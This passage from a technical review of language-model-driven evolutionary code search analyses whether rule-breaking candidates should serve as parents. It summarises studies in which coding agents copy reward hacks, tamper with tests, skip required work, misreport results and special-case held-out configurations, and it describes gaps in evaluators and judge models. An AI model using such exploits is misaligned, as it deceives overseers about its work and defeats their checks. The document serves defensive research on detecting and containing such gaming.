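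ACERL met the constraint in 100% of cases on the eight training problems and 97% on eight slightly altered ones. A leading method for constrained reinforcement learning managed 60% and 63%. These are impressive figures, but the study's own ablation, which swaps out one component at a time, suggests that stochastic ranking accounts for little of the difference:

| How ACERL rated the copies | Training problems | Test problems |
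|---|---:|---:|
| Stochastic ranking | 100% | 97% |
| Weighted sum of reward and penalty | 95% | 92% |
| Rank by reward alone | 93% | 93% |

Even the version that ignored the constraint met it 93% of the time, probably because a fleet that finishes early also tends to have short delays. When the algorithm trained equally on all the problems instead of choosing them adaptively, stochastic ranking did slightly worse than the weighted sum on the training problems, with 91% against 92%.

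The paper also gives a proof that training under stochastic ranking follows the right direction closely. The proof replaces the ranking with a smooth penalty function, P_f·f − (1 − P_f)·φ. Among the six candidates at P_f = 0.45, E scores about 224 on this function and A scores 45, so E would always rank first. The guarantee therefore does not cover the property that makes stochastic ranking attractive, which is that the size of an exploit does not affect the ranking.

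In both studies, a simulator measured the degree of each violation, and the networks could not change how it did so. Breaking a limit did no damage. The operators were also blind, since they added noise to weights or recombined them.

### Language-model loops

No published work appears to test stochastic ranking as the selection rule in a loop where a language model writes the candidates. Some related work instead uses language models to design the constraint handling. *Large Language Model Assisted Automated Algorithm Generation and Evolution via Meta-black-box optimization* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a model to write the update rules of a conventional evolutionary algorithm. The resulting algorithm found feasible solutions on two-thirds of a set of difficult numerical problems, compared with a third to a half for its competitors.

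*Learn to Relax with Large Language Models* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes the most similar method, AutoCO, which was built to solve routing and layout problems. The language model rates the importance of each constraint from 0 to 1 and suggests how far a solver might loosen or tighten it. Each candidate consists of a set of relaxations, an idea for an algorithm, and code that implements the idea, and all three evolve together. A second search explores possible relaxations and passes promising ones to the evolving population. This resembles an ε-level method in which the model chooses a separate ε for each constraint.

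Relaxation helped most where feasible solutions were hard to find. On delivery routes with time windows and a fuel limit, AutoCO solved the largest problems, while three other language-model methods, including FunSearch, found no feasible solution to them in the time allowed. Without the fuel limit, AutoCO did worse than all three on the smallest problems. Removing the relaxations from AutoCO widened the average gap to the best known solutions by about 22%, and removing the exchange between its two searches widened it by 24%.

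The researchers also tested the relaxations separately, with the same basic search, on a task that places facilities inside safety zones. The success rate levelled off at 52% with the original constraints and reached 80% with AutoCO's relaxations, which also outperformed a relaxation designed by an expert. On a harder version with two safety zones, the success rate with AutoCO's relaxations reached 53%.

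These results support the classical argument for the solutions a program produces, whereas selection acts on the programs themselves. AutoCO relaxes the rules for delivery routes and floor plans, and a poor route inside a solver does no harm. It does not test whether a program that breaks the rules makes a good parent.

An experiment could test that directly. It would run one loop, with the same model, prompts and budget, under four selection rules: outright rejection, Deb's rules, the ε-level method and stochastic ranking at P_f = 0.45. Three tasks would cover the main arguments:

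- **Circle packing**, with the total overlap as φ. In a good packing the circles touch, so the best solutions lie on the boundary.
- **Placing models on graphics processors**, where the EvoX search needed a redesign to make further progress. This tests whether infeasible parents help a search cross between designs.
- **Expert placement**, with the share of experts that have no replica as φ. This task has a known exploit, so it shows how often each rule promotes a high-scoring violator.

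All the violations are graded and harmless. The main measure would be the share of runs that reach a preset score with a feasible program. The experimenters should also trace the ancestors of each winning program, because a rule that keeps infeasible candidates has helped only if some winners descend from them. Running each rule with and without the violating parent's code in the prompt would separate the effect of selection from the effect of the model imitating that code.

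The experiment would need far more runs than most studies of these loops report. Detecting a rise in the success rate from 50% to 70%, with the usual 5% significance level and 80% power, would take about 93 runs per rule. At 100 iterations per run, testing the four rules would take roughly 37,000 proposals per task. That is feasible for circle packing but would take a lot of computing time for any task where each evaluation takes hours.

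## What the model copies from rule-breaking candidates in its prompt

The classical argument for keeping infeasible candidates assumes an operator that does not interpret their code. If the parent is D, which skips 30% of its work, a child may inherit the code that causes the skipping, but D does not make the next random change more likely to introduce further skipping.

A language model can inherit code from D too, but it can also use D's method in a program that shares no lines with D. D's presence in the prompt may also suggest to the model that skipping work is acceptable. Either effect would make rule-breaking more common among new candidates, a drawback that did not need to be included in the classical arguments.

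*Overthinking the Truth* (2023) documented the general tendency in classification tasks, where wrong labels on the examples in the prompt made models more likely to give wrong labels themselves. The effect appeared only late in the models' computation, which suggests that they could have answered correctly but copied the error anyway. Two studies from autumn 2026 tested whether coding agents cheat more after reading code that cheats, which is closer to what happens in a search loop.

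### A shared record of other agents' code

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, counting each model session that submitted work as one agent. The problems came from ImpossibleBench. One expected value in the visible tests was wrong, so every correct solution failed a test. The instructions forbade changing the tests or writing code for particular test inputs, and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent cheated if it passed the faulty test by breaking these rules.

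In the team experiments, each agent could open a file of the code its teammates had submitted in the previous round. By default, the label "accepted" meant only that the code had passed the visible tests. When the file contained an accepted cheat, 94% of agents cheated, compared with 4% when it contained only honest work.

One example was enough to produce most of the effect. With a single accepted cheat in the record, GPT-4.1 cheated 86% of the time instead of 9%, and GPT-5.6 Terra 58% instead of 17%. In the first experiment, every agent that cheated wrote original code, so the agents had copied the method without copying the code, which a blind operator cannot do.

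Agents also cheated more when the instructions alone seemed to permit it. In the first round of one experiment, when the record was still empty, 33% of agents cheated. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the instructions saying that code passing the visible tests is accepted. Of the single agents given that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that had an empty record and did not see the sentence. Many search prompts contain something similar, since they tell the model what the evaluator rewards.

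### The effect of a "rejected" label

If an archive keeps E and marks it as infeasible, the model reads working code with a note that the system did not accept it. Vaid's experiments with rejected cheats are the closest available test of this, because they also show a model working rule-breaking code with a negative verdict. The rates below come from several experiments, all with GPT-5.6 Luna.

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
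|---|---:|
| A cheat marked accepted | 96% |
| The same, plus a line saying an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A cheat with no label, and no statement about acceptance | 64% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, nearly always rejecting it | 34% |
| An empty record, and a statement that passing code is accepted | 33% |
| An empty record, and no such statement | 6% |

The reviewer in the fourth row was another copy of the model, which read and labelled each submission. It approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record also cheated.

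How much of that 34% came from seeing the cheat depends on which group it is compared with. It is far above the 6% for agents with an empty record and no statement about acceptance, but about equal to the 33% for agents who had been told that passing code is accepted. When Vaid changed only the label on an identical cheat, marking it rejected reduced copying a good deal, but most agents still copied it.

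This pattern fits both explanations the paper considers. The "accepted" label raises the rate of cheating, as expected if the label acts as permission, and some agents use the cheat whatever its label, as expected if the code supplies a method. Vaid also measured the internal activations of a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, on a scale from 0 (working alone) to 1 (told that cheating was permitted). Agents that saw an accepted cheat averaged 0.49, and those that saw an unlabelled one averaged 0.35. The confidence intervals overlap, so this is only weak evidence that the label itself registers as permission.

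Agents were only slightly less likely to copy an accepted cheat when the record presented it as their own earlier attempt (72 of 84) than when it presented the cheat as a teammate's work (all 84). Search loops usually describe the parent as the current program, and there is no reason to expect that wording to prevent copying. The cheat's real author mattered much more. When an agent had written it, 48 of 84 agents copied it, but only 11 of 84 did when the experimenters had written it. The higher figure is more relevant to search loops because a model writes almost every candidate in them.

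The problem is probably worse in a search loop than in Vaid's experiments, where the agents could ignore the record and write their own solution. A mutation prompt asks the model to improve the parent, so when the parent breaks a rule, the model has to work with the rule-breaking code.

### Transmission from one model to another

Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, studied how cheats pass from one model to another. They trained small open models with reinforcement learning in an environment whose test system had known weaknesses, until the models learned to pass by interfering with the tests. They then gave other models three, five or ten of the resulting passing programs as reference material, told them that each program had passed the automated grader, and asked them to solve a different problem. Telling the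 models that the programs had passed gave them much the same information as Vaid's "accepted" label.

A program counted as a cheat only if it contained a known trick, passed the weak test system and failed a stricter one. The researchers inspected 400 programs labelled this way, and all were cheats. The reference programs solved other problems, so their code was of little direct use, and a model could mainly copy the trick.

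The first column of figures below gives the share of submissions that contained a cheat when models received ten reference programs from one of the trained sources. The second gives the share of cases with at least one cheat, counting only cases in which the first attempt failed. In these cases, the model then received the test system's error output and could revise its program for up to eight rounds.

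| Model reading the programs | First attempt | After failure messages |
|---|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.9% | 17.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 76.7% | 36.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.5% | 80.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 40.9% | 8.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 17.4% | 44.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 16.4% | 59.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.8% | 19.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | 24.9% |

Six other open models, some quite small, stayed below 1% on the first attempt. Hu and colleagues note that a low rate can mean a model was unwilling to cheat or could not work out how.

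The most instructive result is for GPT-5.5, which seemed to ignore such examples on single attempts but cheated in a quarter of the cases where it kept receiving error messages. Repair loops return exactly this kind of message, so they could prompt the same cheating. The two columns have different denominators, though, and selection partly explains why the rate falls for some models. When a model copies the trick on its first attempt, it passes immediately, so that case never enters the second column.

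The cheat's appearance also affected how much it spread. One source mostly used a trick that resembled ordinary test set-up code. The other source's trick looked out of place in a solution and spread much less. With ten examples of this second kind, the rate was 18.6% for Claude Opus 4.7 and zero for GPT-5.5.

The researchers next built chains of six agents running the same untrained model, with each agent after the first reading passing programs from the previous one. Only the first agent saw the original source. On the full set of problems, honest solutions generally diluted the cheats along the chain. On problems that the model solved at most half the time, agents in several chains kept cheating. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the cheats that had looked out of place became more common on these problems from one agent to the next.

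Later agents placed the trick inside otherwise normal programs and added comments justifying it. Qwen3-235B cheated in 12.1% of its submissions after reading five programs from the original source, and in 66.9% after reading five from the sixth agent in one of these chains. Comments are part of a candidate, so an archive would preserve these justifications and the model would see them again.

### When a rare exploit spreads

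Hu and colleagues also derive a propagation factor, which predicts whether a small share of cheats will grow or shrink. Suppose each agent reads k passing programs drawn at random from the previous agent's output, and a small share x of that output cheats. The derivation needs two more quantities:

- θ₁ is the chance that an agent produces a passing cheat when exactly one of the k programs it reads is a cheat.
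- u₀ is the chance that its program passes without cheating when none of them is.

When x is small, the agent sees one cheat with probability of about kx, and hardly ever sees two. About kxθ₁ of its attempts are therefore cheats that pass, while about u₀ of them pass honestly. Among the programs it hands on, the share of cheats is roughly the first number divided by the second:

x_next ≈ (kθ₁/u₀)·x = R·x.

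A rare cheat dies out if R = kθ₁/u₀ is below 1 and spreads if R is above 1. Suppose k = 5, θ₁ = 0.06, and cheats start as 1% of the programs. On problems where half of all attempts pass honestly, R = 5 × 0.06/0.5 = 0.6, and cheats would fall to about 0.1% after four steps. On problems where only a fifth pass honestly, R = 0.3/0.2 = 1.5, and cheats would rise to about 5% over the same four steps. The model copies cheats just as readily in both cases, but they spread more easily on hard problems because there are fewer honest solutions to dilute them.

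The measured values support this. For Gemini 3.1 Pro on hard problems, R was 3.40 (95% interval 1.44 to 6.34) when the cheats came with comments justifying them, and its chains grew. Without such comments, the estimate was below 1. It was also below 1 for the same model on the full problem set and for Gemini 3.5 Flash on both sets, and those chains declined.

In a search loop, u₀ would be the share of proposals that are both honest and good enough to keep. This share can be very low. In the long cache-eviction run, only 12% of proposals reached the archive, which would give R = 2.5 with k = 5 and θ₁ = 0.06. The number of programs in the prompt, k, is a design choice. According to Cheng and colleagues, ShinkaEvolve shows the model a parent and six other programs from the archive, so k = 7. A loop that shows only one program has a lower R if θ₁ stays the same.

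The formula assumes that candidates are read at random, but a search loop favors high scorers, so exploits can spread by selection alone. It also assumes that models cheat only after seeing a cheat. But in *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) tested frontier models in an environment from which the answer could not leak, and nearly every one still tried to find it there instead of solving the problem. These attempts were concentrated on the hardest problems. In *Chasing the Public Score*, users pressed 13 coding agents over many rounds to raise a visible score, and the agents exploited it in 403 of 1,326 runs.

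If new cheats keep appearing, an R below 1 limits their share of the passing programs but doesn't bring it to zero. If new cheats make up 1% of the passing programs at each step and R is 0.6, the total share of cheats, x, settles where x = 0.01 + 0.6x, which gives 2.5%.

A check can lower R. If it accepts a share a_H of cheats and a share a_N of the other passing programs, the factor becomes R·a_H/a_N. With R = 1.5 and a check that accepts 90% of honest programs, the share of cheats falls if the check accepts fewer than 60% of cheats. With R = 3.4 and the same 90%, the limit is about 26%. These limits are modest, but meeting them only stops the share of cheats from growing. A builder who cannot tolerate a single tampered test needs a much better check.

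Adding honest examples also reduces cheating. Hu and colleagues mixed correct solutions into the programs available to each agent in the Gemini 3.1 Pro chains. The cheats persisted when the added solutions made up about 36% of the candidate programs and declined at 53% or more, close to the threshold the formula had predicted.

### Where the evidence disagrees

Claude Opus 5.5 followed the rule throughout Vaid's experiments. It reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where the prompt showed an accepted cheat, while every OpenAI model in the study cheated more after being shown one. Hu and colleagues found nearly the reverse ordering of the two companies' models, with frequent cheating by Claude Opus 4.7 and almost none by GPT-5.5 on first attempts.

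No model served as a reader in both studies, so a change between versions could explain the difference. The set-up could also explain it. Vaid's agents had an explicit rule against cheating and no honest way to pass. In the other study, the problems were solvable, but the instructions did not mention cheating, and the tricks interfered with the test system instead of targeting particular inputs. A builder therefore cannot rely on either ranking to choose a safe model.

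*Do AI Coding Agents Cheat on Tests?* (Mawer, 2026) reports a smaller test in which the coding agent Claude Code ran 200 times on a small repository whose tests contradicted each other. In some conditions the repository already contained an approved shortcut that made a different impossible test pass, but none of the 200 runs copied it.

This is limited evidence against the larger studies. It covers one tiny repository and two models, Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, from the company whose model also resisted in Vaid's study. Only 80 of the runs worked on code that contained the shortcut, and zero out of 80 is compatible with a true rate of nearly 4%. Mawer attributes the difference to Vaid's acceptance rule, but the choice of models could explain it equally well.

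Mawer's other result, that none of those 80 runs removed the old shortcut, matters more for a search loop. The agents passed the violation on by leaving it in place, though they did not imitate it. If a loop keeps an infeasible parent so that the model can repair it, the prompt should include an instruction to remove the violation, because a request to improve the score gives the model no reason to do so.

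Newer models may also cheat less. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. The report concerns cheating in general, and a model that seldom cheats without an example may still copy one in its prompt. GPT-4.1's cheating rate rose from 9% to 86% after one example.

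Both main studies gave agents programming problems with pass-or-fail tests, and neither ran an evolutionary search. The agents did not modify a parent program, no archive ranked programs by a graded score, and there was no selection over hundreds of iterations. The studies establish that reading a cheat can cause cheating, but they do not measure how often this happens when a search loop shows the model a near miss like C.

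### What remains of the case for infeasible parents

The harm from showing a model a violating candidate depends on how many violations the check misses. Suppose it misses 5% of cheats. If 6% of 1,000 proposals are cheats, three get through. If seeing the violating candidate raises that rate to 34%, 17 get through, and each can become an example in a later prompt. The loop also wastes 340 proposals on cheating instead of 60.

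If no rule-breaking candidate can pass the check, the only harm in the model copying one is wasted effort. Gurkan and colleagues returned malformed programs to the model with the reason for the failure, and allowed up to five retries before switching to a second model. Every chain in their experiments reached its full length, so showing the model broken programs did no lasting damage there.

Showing the model rule-breaking candidates therefore still makes sense for limits such as cost and running time, because an external meter measures them and the best designs lie near the limit. A model shown an agent that costs $10.50 when the limit is $10 may propose agents that also overspend, but the meter will record their cost too. The useful idea in the original agent may justify a few wasted proposals.

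Present evidence does not support keeping candidates in the prompt if they tamper with tests, hide data or misreport results. The expected benefit was already small, because there is little to gain from searching near the boundary of rules against such behavior. The harm can now be measured, and for some models it is large. The lack of evidence from evolutionary search justifies running the experiment on harmless tasks, but it does not justify keeping these candidates in the prompt.

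A program that fails through an honest mistake can also be a bad parent. *Is Evolution Worth Its Tokens?* (2026) describes one programming problem on which an evolutionary loop, FlashEvolve, sometimes scored zero. In each of those runs, the first program that the loop kept as its best had passed no test. Later failures only tied with it, so the loop kept returning to it. In one batch, none of FlashEvolve's 198 programs was valid. A simpler method that always revised its latest program, whether or not it worked, produced valid programs 46% of the time. Starting from a failed program was less of a problem than returning to the same one repeatedly.

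### Learning from failures without showing the code

A failed candidate contains information that a builder may want to keep. The builder can pass some of it to the model in several ways without including the program.

| Method | What reaches the model | Tested on cheating? |
|---|---|---|
| Verbal summary | A description of what failed and why | Partly |
| Warning | A statement that a particular act is forbidden | Yes, outside evolutionary search |
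| Violation count | A number for each constraint | Apparently not |
| Separate pool | Nothing, if the loop never draws prompts from it | Apparently not |

**Verbal summaries** have the best evidence from a real search loop, but that evidence concerns low-scoring attempts rather than rule violations. *PACEvolve* (Yan, Peng and colleagues, 2026) argues that a growing history of failed attempts biases a model towards similar ideas. The baseline added a summary of every attempt to the prompt. The alternative grouped attempts by idea, condensed older results into short findings and dropped the least promising ideas. Over ten runs of 1,000 iterations on an equation-finding task, the alternative improved the average and best results. The worst runs remained stuck because the method never removed a leading idea that was a dead end.

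*Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) gives examples of the same problem in ordinary conversations, where errors in a model's earlier answers carried over into later ones. Leaving the earlier answers out of the prompt avoided these errors. The examples were selected to illustrate the problem, so they don't show how common it is.

Vaid's experiments partly test whether seeing a cheat leads to more cheating. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those whose first record had been empty. The gap narrowed to 39% versus 32% when a fresh agent received only the first agent's written notes instead of the full history.

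But a summary can also pass on the method of cheating. Hu and colleagues had their cheating models write plans in plain language for other models to implement. Given plans from one of these models and a single attempt at each problem, Gemini 3.1 Pro cheated on 13.3% of problems and Llama-3.3-70B on 16.0%. Neither cheated when given plans from a normal model. A summary should therefore say which rule the candidate broke, but not how. "The candidate changed a protected file" is enough. Ordinary software can fill in such a sentence from the check's result, which is safer than asking a model to describe the failure in its own words.

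**Warnings** are the most thoroughly tested option. In one of Vaid's experiments, a teammate's message that named the faulty test and the rule reduced the number of agents that cheated from 54 of 84 to 18. In another, where the record contained one cheater, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 cheated after one warning, and 2 cheated after two warnings.

The effect of warnings depended on their timing and placement. Once the record had marked the cheat as accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite the warning, compared with 20% when the cheat had no label. A note above an honest agent's code in the record made almost no difference: 78 of 84 agents cheated with the note, compared with 81 without it. In a search loop, a warning probably belongs in the instructions rather than in a comment inside an archived program.

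*Component-Aware Feedback for Self-Evolving Programs* (2026) states in every mutation prompt that reading the correct answers or importing the evaluator is prohibited. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, tested the effect of such prohibitions using 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. The strictest version, which listed the forbidden acts and threatened automatic failure, reduced cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four models cheated more with it than without it. Some of the remaining cheating also moved from searching the web to probing the test environment, so a check for web searches might have missed it.

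Warnings attached to code seem less effective when a loop also trains its model on the archive. *Learning from Negative Examples* (2025) reports that models fine-tuned on insecure code marked as something not to use later wrote insecure code 76.7% of the time. The rate was 83.3% after training on the same kind of code without warnings, and 16.7% before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, so warnings in a prompt may work differently.

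**Violation counts** would give the model a number without an example, such as "12 of the last 50 candidates failed the protected-file check". The model would learn which rule needs attention without seeing how to break it. But Vaid found that 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test, compared with none when the record was empty. A long list of failures may therefore suggest to the model that honest work does not succeed, even if the list shows no cheating.

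**Separate pools** protect the model only if nothing in the infeasible pool enters a prompt. A classical search with two populations draws parents from both, which would expose the model to rule-breaking candidates just as a mixed archive does. The loop can instead use the infeasible pool to screen new proposals. Yan and colleagues keep a permanent record of discarded ideas so that the search does not spend time on them again. To catch cheats, the screen would have to compare what programs do rather than their text, because the agents that copied a cheat in Vaid's first experiment all wrote original code.

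Vaid leaves the removal of rejected cheats from the shared record to future work. There is a good argument that removal would work in a search loop, because past candidates reach the model only through the prompt. But a removed program can still influence the search through its descendants. If a check shows that a parent in the archive was a cheat, the loop has to find and recheck the children written while that parent was in the prompt, along with any summaries that describe it.

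## How selection finds gaps in the constraint check

A loop can remove a cheat and recheck its descendants only if some check has caught the cheat. Penalties, repair, feasibility-first selection and stochastic ranking all use the measured violation φ. If the check fails to detect that E skips work and reports φ = 0, no error message prompts a repair, and the other three methods rank E first. With a working check, stochastic ranking put E first only 9.5% of the time.

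### The chance of one false accept

Suppose each candidate is an exploit with probability p, and the check passes exploits at rate β. If candidates are independent, the chance of at least one false accept among N of them is

1 − (1 − pβ)^N.

With p = 0.01 and β = 0.05, one candidate in 100 is an exploit and the check catches 95% of them. The chance of accepting at least one exploit is about 10% for 200 candidates and 98% for 8,000, so a check that did well in a pilot run can fail in a long one. To keep the chance at 10% for 8,000 candidates, the check could miss only about one exploit in 800, instead of one in 20.

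Real runs give similar figures. In *Evolution or Illusion?*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) ran a search method called AdaEvolve 40 times on a transaction-scheduling task, with 200 proposals per run. In two runs, the best program passed the validity check while leaving out nearly all the work. A 5% chance per run corresponds to a pβ of about 0.00026, half the value in the example. Someone who looked at only three of the 40 runs would have had a 15% chance of seeing the exploit. With only two cases, the true chance per run could be anywhere from about 0.6% to 17%.

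Selection can find such gaps without a language model. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu et al., 2026) describes a 2001 experiment with small self-copying programs that mutated and competed. The researchers tested each mutant in isolation and discarded any that copied itself faster than its parent. Copying rates rose anyway, because programs evolved that stopped copying when they received the test inputs.

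### How one false accept takes over an archive

The formula covers only the first false accept. After that, candidates are no longer independent, because the exploit becomes a parent.

An exploit can spread quickly under the official OpenEvolve settings that *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026) reports. The population has five islands with at most five programs each. The loop draws a parent from the top 20% by score with probability 0.7, and from the rest otherwise. If it does this within each island, the top 20% is a single program, so an exploit that reaches first place becomes the parent of about 70% of the island's new candidates.

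If nine in ten of the exploiting program's children keep the exploit, the share of exploits among the island's new candidates rises from 1% to at least 63%. Nearly all of these exploits pass the check, since they use a gap that has already let one through. They also outscore the valid programs and push them out of the island's five places. Once exploits hold all five, every parent is an exploit. Every 50 candidates, the loop copies the top programs to neighbouring islands, which spreads the exploit further.

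An honest program can't win its place back by improving, because the exploit's score is out of its reach.

### An audit of 600 runs

The best evidence on how often this happens comes from Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*. They examined 600 runs of 200 proposals each, covering five tasks and three search methods (OpenEvolve, EvoX and AdaEvolve), all with GPT-5 mini. For comparison, they also had the model write 8,000 independent programs per task from the task description alone.

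Three of the five scorers accepted programs that skipped most of the task.

| Task | What the scorer accepted | Runs whose best program did this |
|---|---|---:|
| Transaction scheduling | A schedule with 3 of 300 transactions | 3 of 120 |
| Data transfer between clouds | A plan that sent no data | 2 of 113 |
| Data transfer between clouds | A working plan that misreported its price | 2 of 113 |
| Serving requests to language models | A server that answered 2% of requests | 22 of 120 |
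| Circle packing | Nothing invalid | 0 of 120 |
| Heilbronn triangle problem | Nothing invalid | 0 of 120 |

(The Heilbronn problem is to place points in a triangle so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible.)

In transaction scheduling, each program had to order three workloads of 100 transactions so that they finished quickly. The validity check confirmed that a schedule didn't repeat any transaction, but not that it included all 100. AdaEvolve's best program scheduled only one transaction per workload and scored 21,277, about five times the best result from independent sampling. OpenEvolve's best program left out about 45 transactions from one workload and scored 4,973. EvoX's best program scored 4,386, the lowest of the three, and was the only one that scheduled every transaction.

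The exploit also spread within runs. In the worst run, the 69 highest-scoring distinct programs all used the same exploit, and more than a third of all candidates had the score it produced.

Oved and colleagues then gave each run credit only for its best program that scheduled every transaction. At equal token cost, AdaEvolve's advantage over independent sampling fell from a ratio of 5.06 to 1.02. OpenEvolve's fell from 1.14 to 1.02, and EvoX's stayed at 1.04. The researchers had to drop three runs because programs using the exploit filled the upper part of those runs' archives.

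The number of exploits also depends on the model. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, all 118 winning transaction programs the researchers checked scheduled every transaction, though three winners on the data-transfer task misreported their price. Anyone who changes the model should therefore retest the evaluator.

In most of these cases, the evaluator relied on something the candidate supplied. The transaction check compared a schedule with itself instead of with the workload, and the data-transfer simulator calculated prices from network data in the submitted plan. *Vulcan* (2025) describes the same problem in a search for caching rules, where programs consistently under-reported their memory use. This accounted for part of an apparent improvement of 3–5.1% over a simple baseline. The missing length check in the cache-eviction study was another such gap, and Poudel and colleagues note that two structurally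 different exploits used it. The audit found no exploits in circle packing or the Heilbronn problem, where the evaluators tested the output directly.

### Whether the search needs parents

The same study compared evolution with independent sampling. An evolutionary prompt contains the parent and part of the archive, so each proposal used 16,000 to 39,000 tokens, compared with 4,100 to 6,000 for an independent sample. Comparisons that gave both methods the same number of programs had therefore given evolution about six times as much computation.

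With equal tokens and the exploits removed, evolution beat sampling by 5% or less in 11 of the 15 comparisons and lost very slightly in one. It won by 23–28% in the other three, all on the Heilbronn problem, where improving a good program kept producing better results.

Exploits are much less dangerous in a loop without parents. The model is never shown an earlier exploit, so it can't copy one, and a wrongly accepted program has no descendants. If the audit finds an exploit, the builder deletes that one program and moves on to the next. The builder also doesn't have to decide how to rank violating candidates as parents.

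Sampling still needs a good check because it produces about 5.7 times as many candidates for the same number of tokens, which raises the chance of a false accept in the example from 10% to about 43%. The builder still has to audit the highest-scoring candidates.

There are also reasons not to abandon evolution on this evidence. The comparison used only about a fifth of the evolutionary runs' proposals, because the pool of independent samples was too small to match the rest. At that point evolution was still improving and independent sampling had nearly stopped improving, so the margins are lower bounds. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, evolution won by 53–59% on the data-transfer task, where it had shown almost no advantage with GPT-5 mini. None of the five tasks involved evolving a coding agent, which may be too large for a model to write well in a single attempt.

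Combining independent sampling with evolution may work better than either alone. Sakarvadia, Ciccone and Raffel (2026), in *Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery*, used part of a fixed token budget to make independent changes to a starting program, then began an evolutionary search from the best results. Across five tasks, this beat both pure sampling and pure evolution on average, and it improved the scores of three established systems by 2–21%. The switch between the two phases is also a good time to audit the candidates thoroughly, since none has any descendants yet.

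### Score caps and model judges

Sakarvadia and colleagues also found exploits in the data-transfer task when they read programs by hand. Some programs tried to use the evaluator to test possible answers instead of planning the transfer from the information provided. Genuine programs scored about 0.01 at most, while exploits typically exceeded 0.015, so the researchers discarded every result above 0.015.

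A cap like this takes one line of code, but it works only when the builder knows roughly how high a legitimate score can go. It would also reject a real breakthrough that scored above the cap. In the transaction task, a cap at one and a half times the best legitimate score would be about 6,600, which would remove the program that scored 21,277 but keep the one that scored 4,973 by dropping 45 transactions. If the loop applies the cap only after the run, the exploits may already have served as parents.

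A judge model can also have gaps. Dharna and colleagues describe an evolutionary search for prompts that would make a language model give unsafe answers, which its developers wanted to find and fix. A second model estimated the probability that each answer was unsafe, and the search used this as the score. The search produced prompts so unusual that the second model began to classify safe answers as unsafe, and the archive filled with prompts that didn't work. The developers replaced the score with a judge that compared answers with each other. This was harder to fool, though the account gives no error rates for either method.

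### A second agent that reads the code

Ishibashi and colleagues built Vesper, a search loop in which a second agent inspects each candidate after the evaluator scores it. The agent judges whether the code solves the problem or exploits the scoring, and a candidate flagged as an exploit can't become a parent. If the agent recognises an exploit, this stops it before it can spread through the population.

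The experiment used circle packing with 26 circles and a limit of 40 million tokens per run. A stronger and a weaker GPT model wrote the programs, and the weaker one did all the inspecting. In half the settings, the agents could also look up earlier attempts.

| Model writing the programs | Programs per run, without and with inspection | Best valid score, without and with inspection | Share flagged |
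|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Stronger | 452, 338 | 2.63599, 2.63599 | 7.8% |
| Stronger, with history | 742, 568 | 2.63599, 2.63110 | 16.6% |
| Weaker | 110, 101 | 2.63586, 2.62721 | 0% |
| Weaker, with history | 90, 87 | 2.63598, 2.61232 | 0% |

For the stronger model, inspection reduced the number of programs by about a quarter. The paper says inspection improved this model's results, but its figures show that the best valid score with inspection was the same in one setting and lower in the other. Each setting had only two runs, so small differences in score mean little.

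Without inspection, the stronger model's highest raw score was above ten billion, on a task where the true answer is about 2.636. The researchers afterwards excluded any score above 3. On this task, that simple cap recovered the best valid program with almost no effort, and the exploits had not prevented the search from finding it. Inspection should help more where exploits have plausible scores, as in the transaction task, but the study didn't test that.

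The flagged shares matter more than the scores. If they are close to p, the true rate of exploits, then p was around 0.08 to 0.17 for the stronger model, much higher than the 0.01 in the example. With p = 0.078 and a check that misses 5% of exploits, a run of 338 programs would have a 73% chance of at least one false accept.

The inspecting agent should not see the candidate's comments. Dharna and colleagues describe a system in which one model wrote programming puzzles and another labelled the skills they required. The first model began adding comments that listed skills the code didn't use, and the second copied those skills into its labels. The developers fixed this by showing the labelling model only the code, without comments.

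### Held-out cases and re-running winners

A held-out check tests the final program on cases that the search never used. In *Gaming Without an Attacker* (Gallego, 2026), three frontier models each optimised programs for graphics processors in a loop that kept one parent and replaced it whenever a child scored higher. Of the 53 final programs that beat their starting point by at least 5%, 16 (30%) showed no improvement when tested on a held-out configuration.

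Most of the failures came from programs that treated the measured configurations as special cases. One program was 8.14 times as fast as the original on the configurations used in the search but 10% slower on the held-out one. No prompt had suggested gaming the benchmark, and the instructions required code that worked for general settings.

Checking only whether the held-out output was correct would have caught two of the 16. Most of the others gave correct answers slowly, so the held-out test must also measure the score.

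The held-out cases also have to be hard to guess. Three task descriptions accidentally revealed the held-out configuration, and four programs passed by including a special branch for it. When Gallego removed the disclosures and ran these tasks again, the branches disappeared. In one case, speed on the held-out configuration fell from 2.31 times the original to 0.68 times. Models could still guess configurations that came from a short public list, such as standard sizes in cryptography, but changes to the distribution of the input data were much harder to guess.

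A held-out check also wears out with use. Each time the loop accepts or rejects a candidate on the basis of the check, the search gains at least one bit of information about the test cases. Gallego derives a limit on how far the measured average can exceed the true one. For k bits of feedback and N test cases drawn at random, the excess is, with 95% confidence, at most

B·√(((k + 1)·ln 2 + ln 20)/(2N)),

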